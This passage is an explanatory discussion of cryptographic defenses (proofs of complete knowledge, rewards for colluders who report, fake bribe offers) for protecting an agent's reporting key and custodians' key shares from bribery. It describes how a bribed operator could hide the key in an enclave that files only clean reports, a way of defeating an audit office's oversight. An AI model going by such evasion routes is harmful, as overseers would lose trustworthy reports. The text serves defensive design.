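An ordinary proof of knowledge shows that someone can answer questions about a secret key, but not that one person has the key, because several people could compute the answers under MPC or keep the key in an enclave. In 2024, Mahimna Kelkar and other researchers proposed proofs of complete knowledge, which are meant to show that the prover has the key in readable form.

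In *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026), the prover must hash a huge number of inputs. The method assumes that only a fraction of this hashing can be done inside MPC or an enclave, so the prover has to see the other inputs, which are enough to reveal the key.

The earlier proof that someone knows the exponent 5 shows why. With the random number 9 and the challenge 3, the answer was 2 modulo 11. With the same random number and the challenge 4, the answer is 9 + 4 × 5 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11. Anyone who sees both answers can subtract them to get the secret, 7 − 2 = 5. A proof of complete knowledge makes the prover's machine hash many such answers until it finds ones whose hashes have a required pattern. Only those answers go to the verifier, so the verifier doesn't learn the key, but the machine that did the hashing could have worked out the key.

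Computing so many hashes is hard even for an honest prover, and the original proposals suggested using outdated Bitcoin mining hardware. D'Antona and colleagues instead make each hash depend on the previous one. An ordinary processor can compute a chain of a million hashes in about a second. Under MPC, the same chain would take more than eight minutes, even if each hash needed only one exchange of messages with a half-millisecond delay. They also propose a version that needs a lot of memory throughout, which makes it harder to run in an enclave.

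These proofs were designed for problems such as vote selling, and they probably suit the agent's reporting key better than the custodians' shares. A bribed operator could lock the agent's key in an enclave that files only clean reports, then show the supplier the enclave's attestation as a receipt. The audit office could prevent this by requiring a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that the operator can read the key. The supplier then can't be sure that no other reports went out under that key.

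The proof is too weak for custodians because it doesn't show how many copies of a share exist. The evaluator could give the proof using a readable copy of its share while keeping another copy in an enclave that serves the supplier. A custodian also couldn't give the proof if it followed the advice to keep its share in hardware that can't export it. Protecting shares from theft and broad court orders seems more valuable to the purchasing company than the proof.

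### Rewards for colluders who report each other

*Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) studies protocols in which a colluder can submit cryptographic proof against the others. The proof might be a solved puzzle, and the reward for submitting it might come from the deposits.

Suppose the provider and the evaluator have each deposited $3 million, and the supplier pays each of them $1 million for its share. If neither reports the sale, each gains $1 million. If the evaluator reports it, keeps its own deposit and receives the provider's, the evaluator gains $4 million and the provider loses $2 million overall. The provider has the same incentive to report the evaluator, so neither can safely trust the other.

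The colluders can respond by agreeing in advance to penalise anyone who defects, which Kelkar and colleagues call smart collusion. For example, each puts $4 million into an automatic contract that returns the money only if nobody reports the sale. Reporting would then earn the evaluator nothing (1 + 3 − 4 = 0, in millions of dollars), while staying silent would earn $1 million. Anonymous reporting doesn't solve the problem, because the contract can keep everyone's money whenever a report appears.

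Kelkar and colleagues prove that no protocol is unconditionally secure against smart collusion, even if reports are anonymous and expose every colluder. Their protocol requires only a small deposit and can protect against smart collusion even if the colluders pledge each other roughly t times that amount. Under a 2-of-3 rule, it would withstand pledges of up to about twice the deposit, whereas the simple reward in the example fails once each colluder pledges more than its $3 million deposit.

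Larger deposits help because colluders must lock up more money themselves. But a wealthy coercer could lend them the money, since it would get it back if they kept quiet. The purchasing company should therefore base the deposits on what the richest likely coercer could pledge, because a deposit large enough to stop a parts supplier may be trivial to an AI developer.

### Offers that come from the audit office

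Goyal and colleagues mention that the person buying shares might secretly be the client's own agent. The purchasing company could use this idea to look for colluders without waiting for one to confess. It could have someone try to bribe each custodian from time to time, just as it slips improper requests into its rehearsals.

Suppose a custodian receives one genuine offer every four years and one fake offer every year, so four in five offers are fake. Accepting a fake offer costs the custodian $10 million and brings no bribe. Even if genuine sales always went unnoticed, the supplier would have to offer more than $40 million to make accepting worth the risk. This is far more than in the earlier table, and it doesn't depend on MPC being slow or on anyone finding a decoder.

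The calculation assumes that custodians can't tell the offers apart. A genuine supplier might prove itself by paying $1 million in advance, which the audit office would hesitate to match. A dishonest auditor could also use a fake purchase to frame someone, because any two custodians can compute the third one's share. The company would therefore need other evidence, such as a recording of the negotiation, and the custodians' contracts should define what counts as proof. There is no known trial of this method with key custodians.

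### Custodians that fines don't frighten

Fines deter companies better than they deter states. A regulator's lost deposit comes out of the public budget, and a government that badly wants a report can replace the money. The officials involved may fear prosecution, but not when their own government has told them to cooperate.

An automatic judge also can't distinguish bribery from obedience to a court order. If two custodians gave their strings to the police and the police solved the puzzle, anyone who obtained the solution could use it to claim the deposits. The company could have a person review each case before confiscating deposits, but custodians under a secret order might not be allowed to defend themselves.

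The purchasing company should therefore leave the regulator out when it calculates the cost of bribery. If a government can use the regulator's share for free, it needs to bribe only one private custodian under a 2-of-3 rule, at $2 million in the earlier example. Under a 3-of-5 rule with one regulator, it would need to bribe two, for $4 million.
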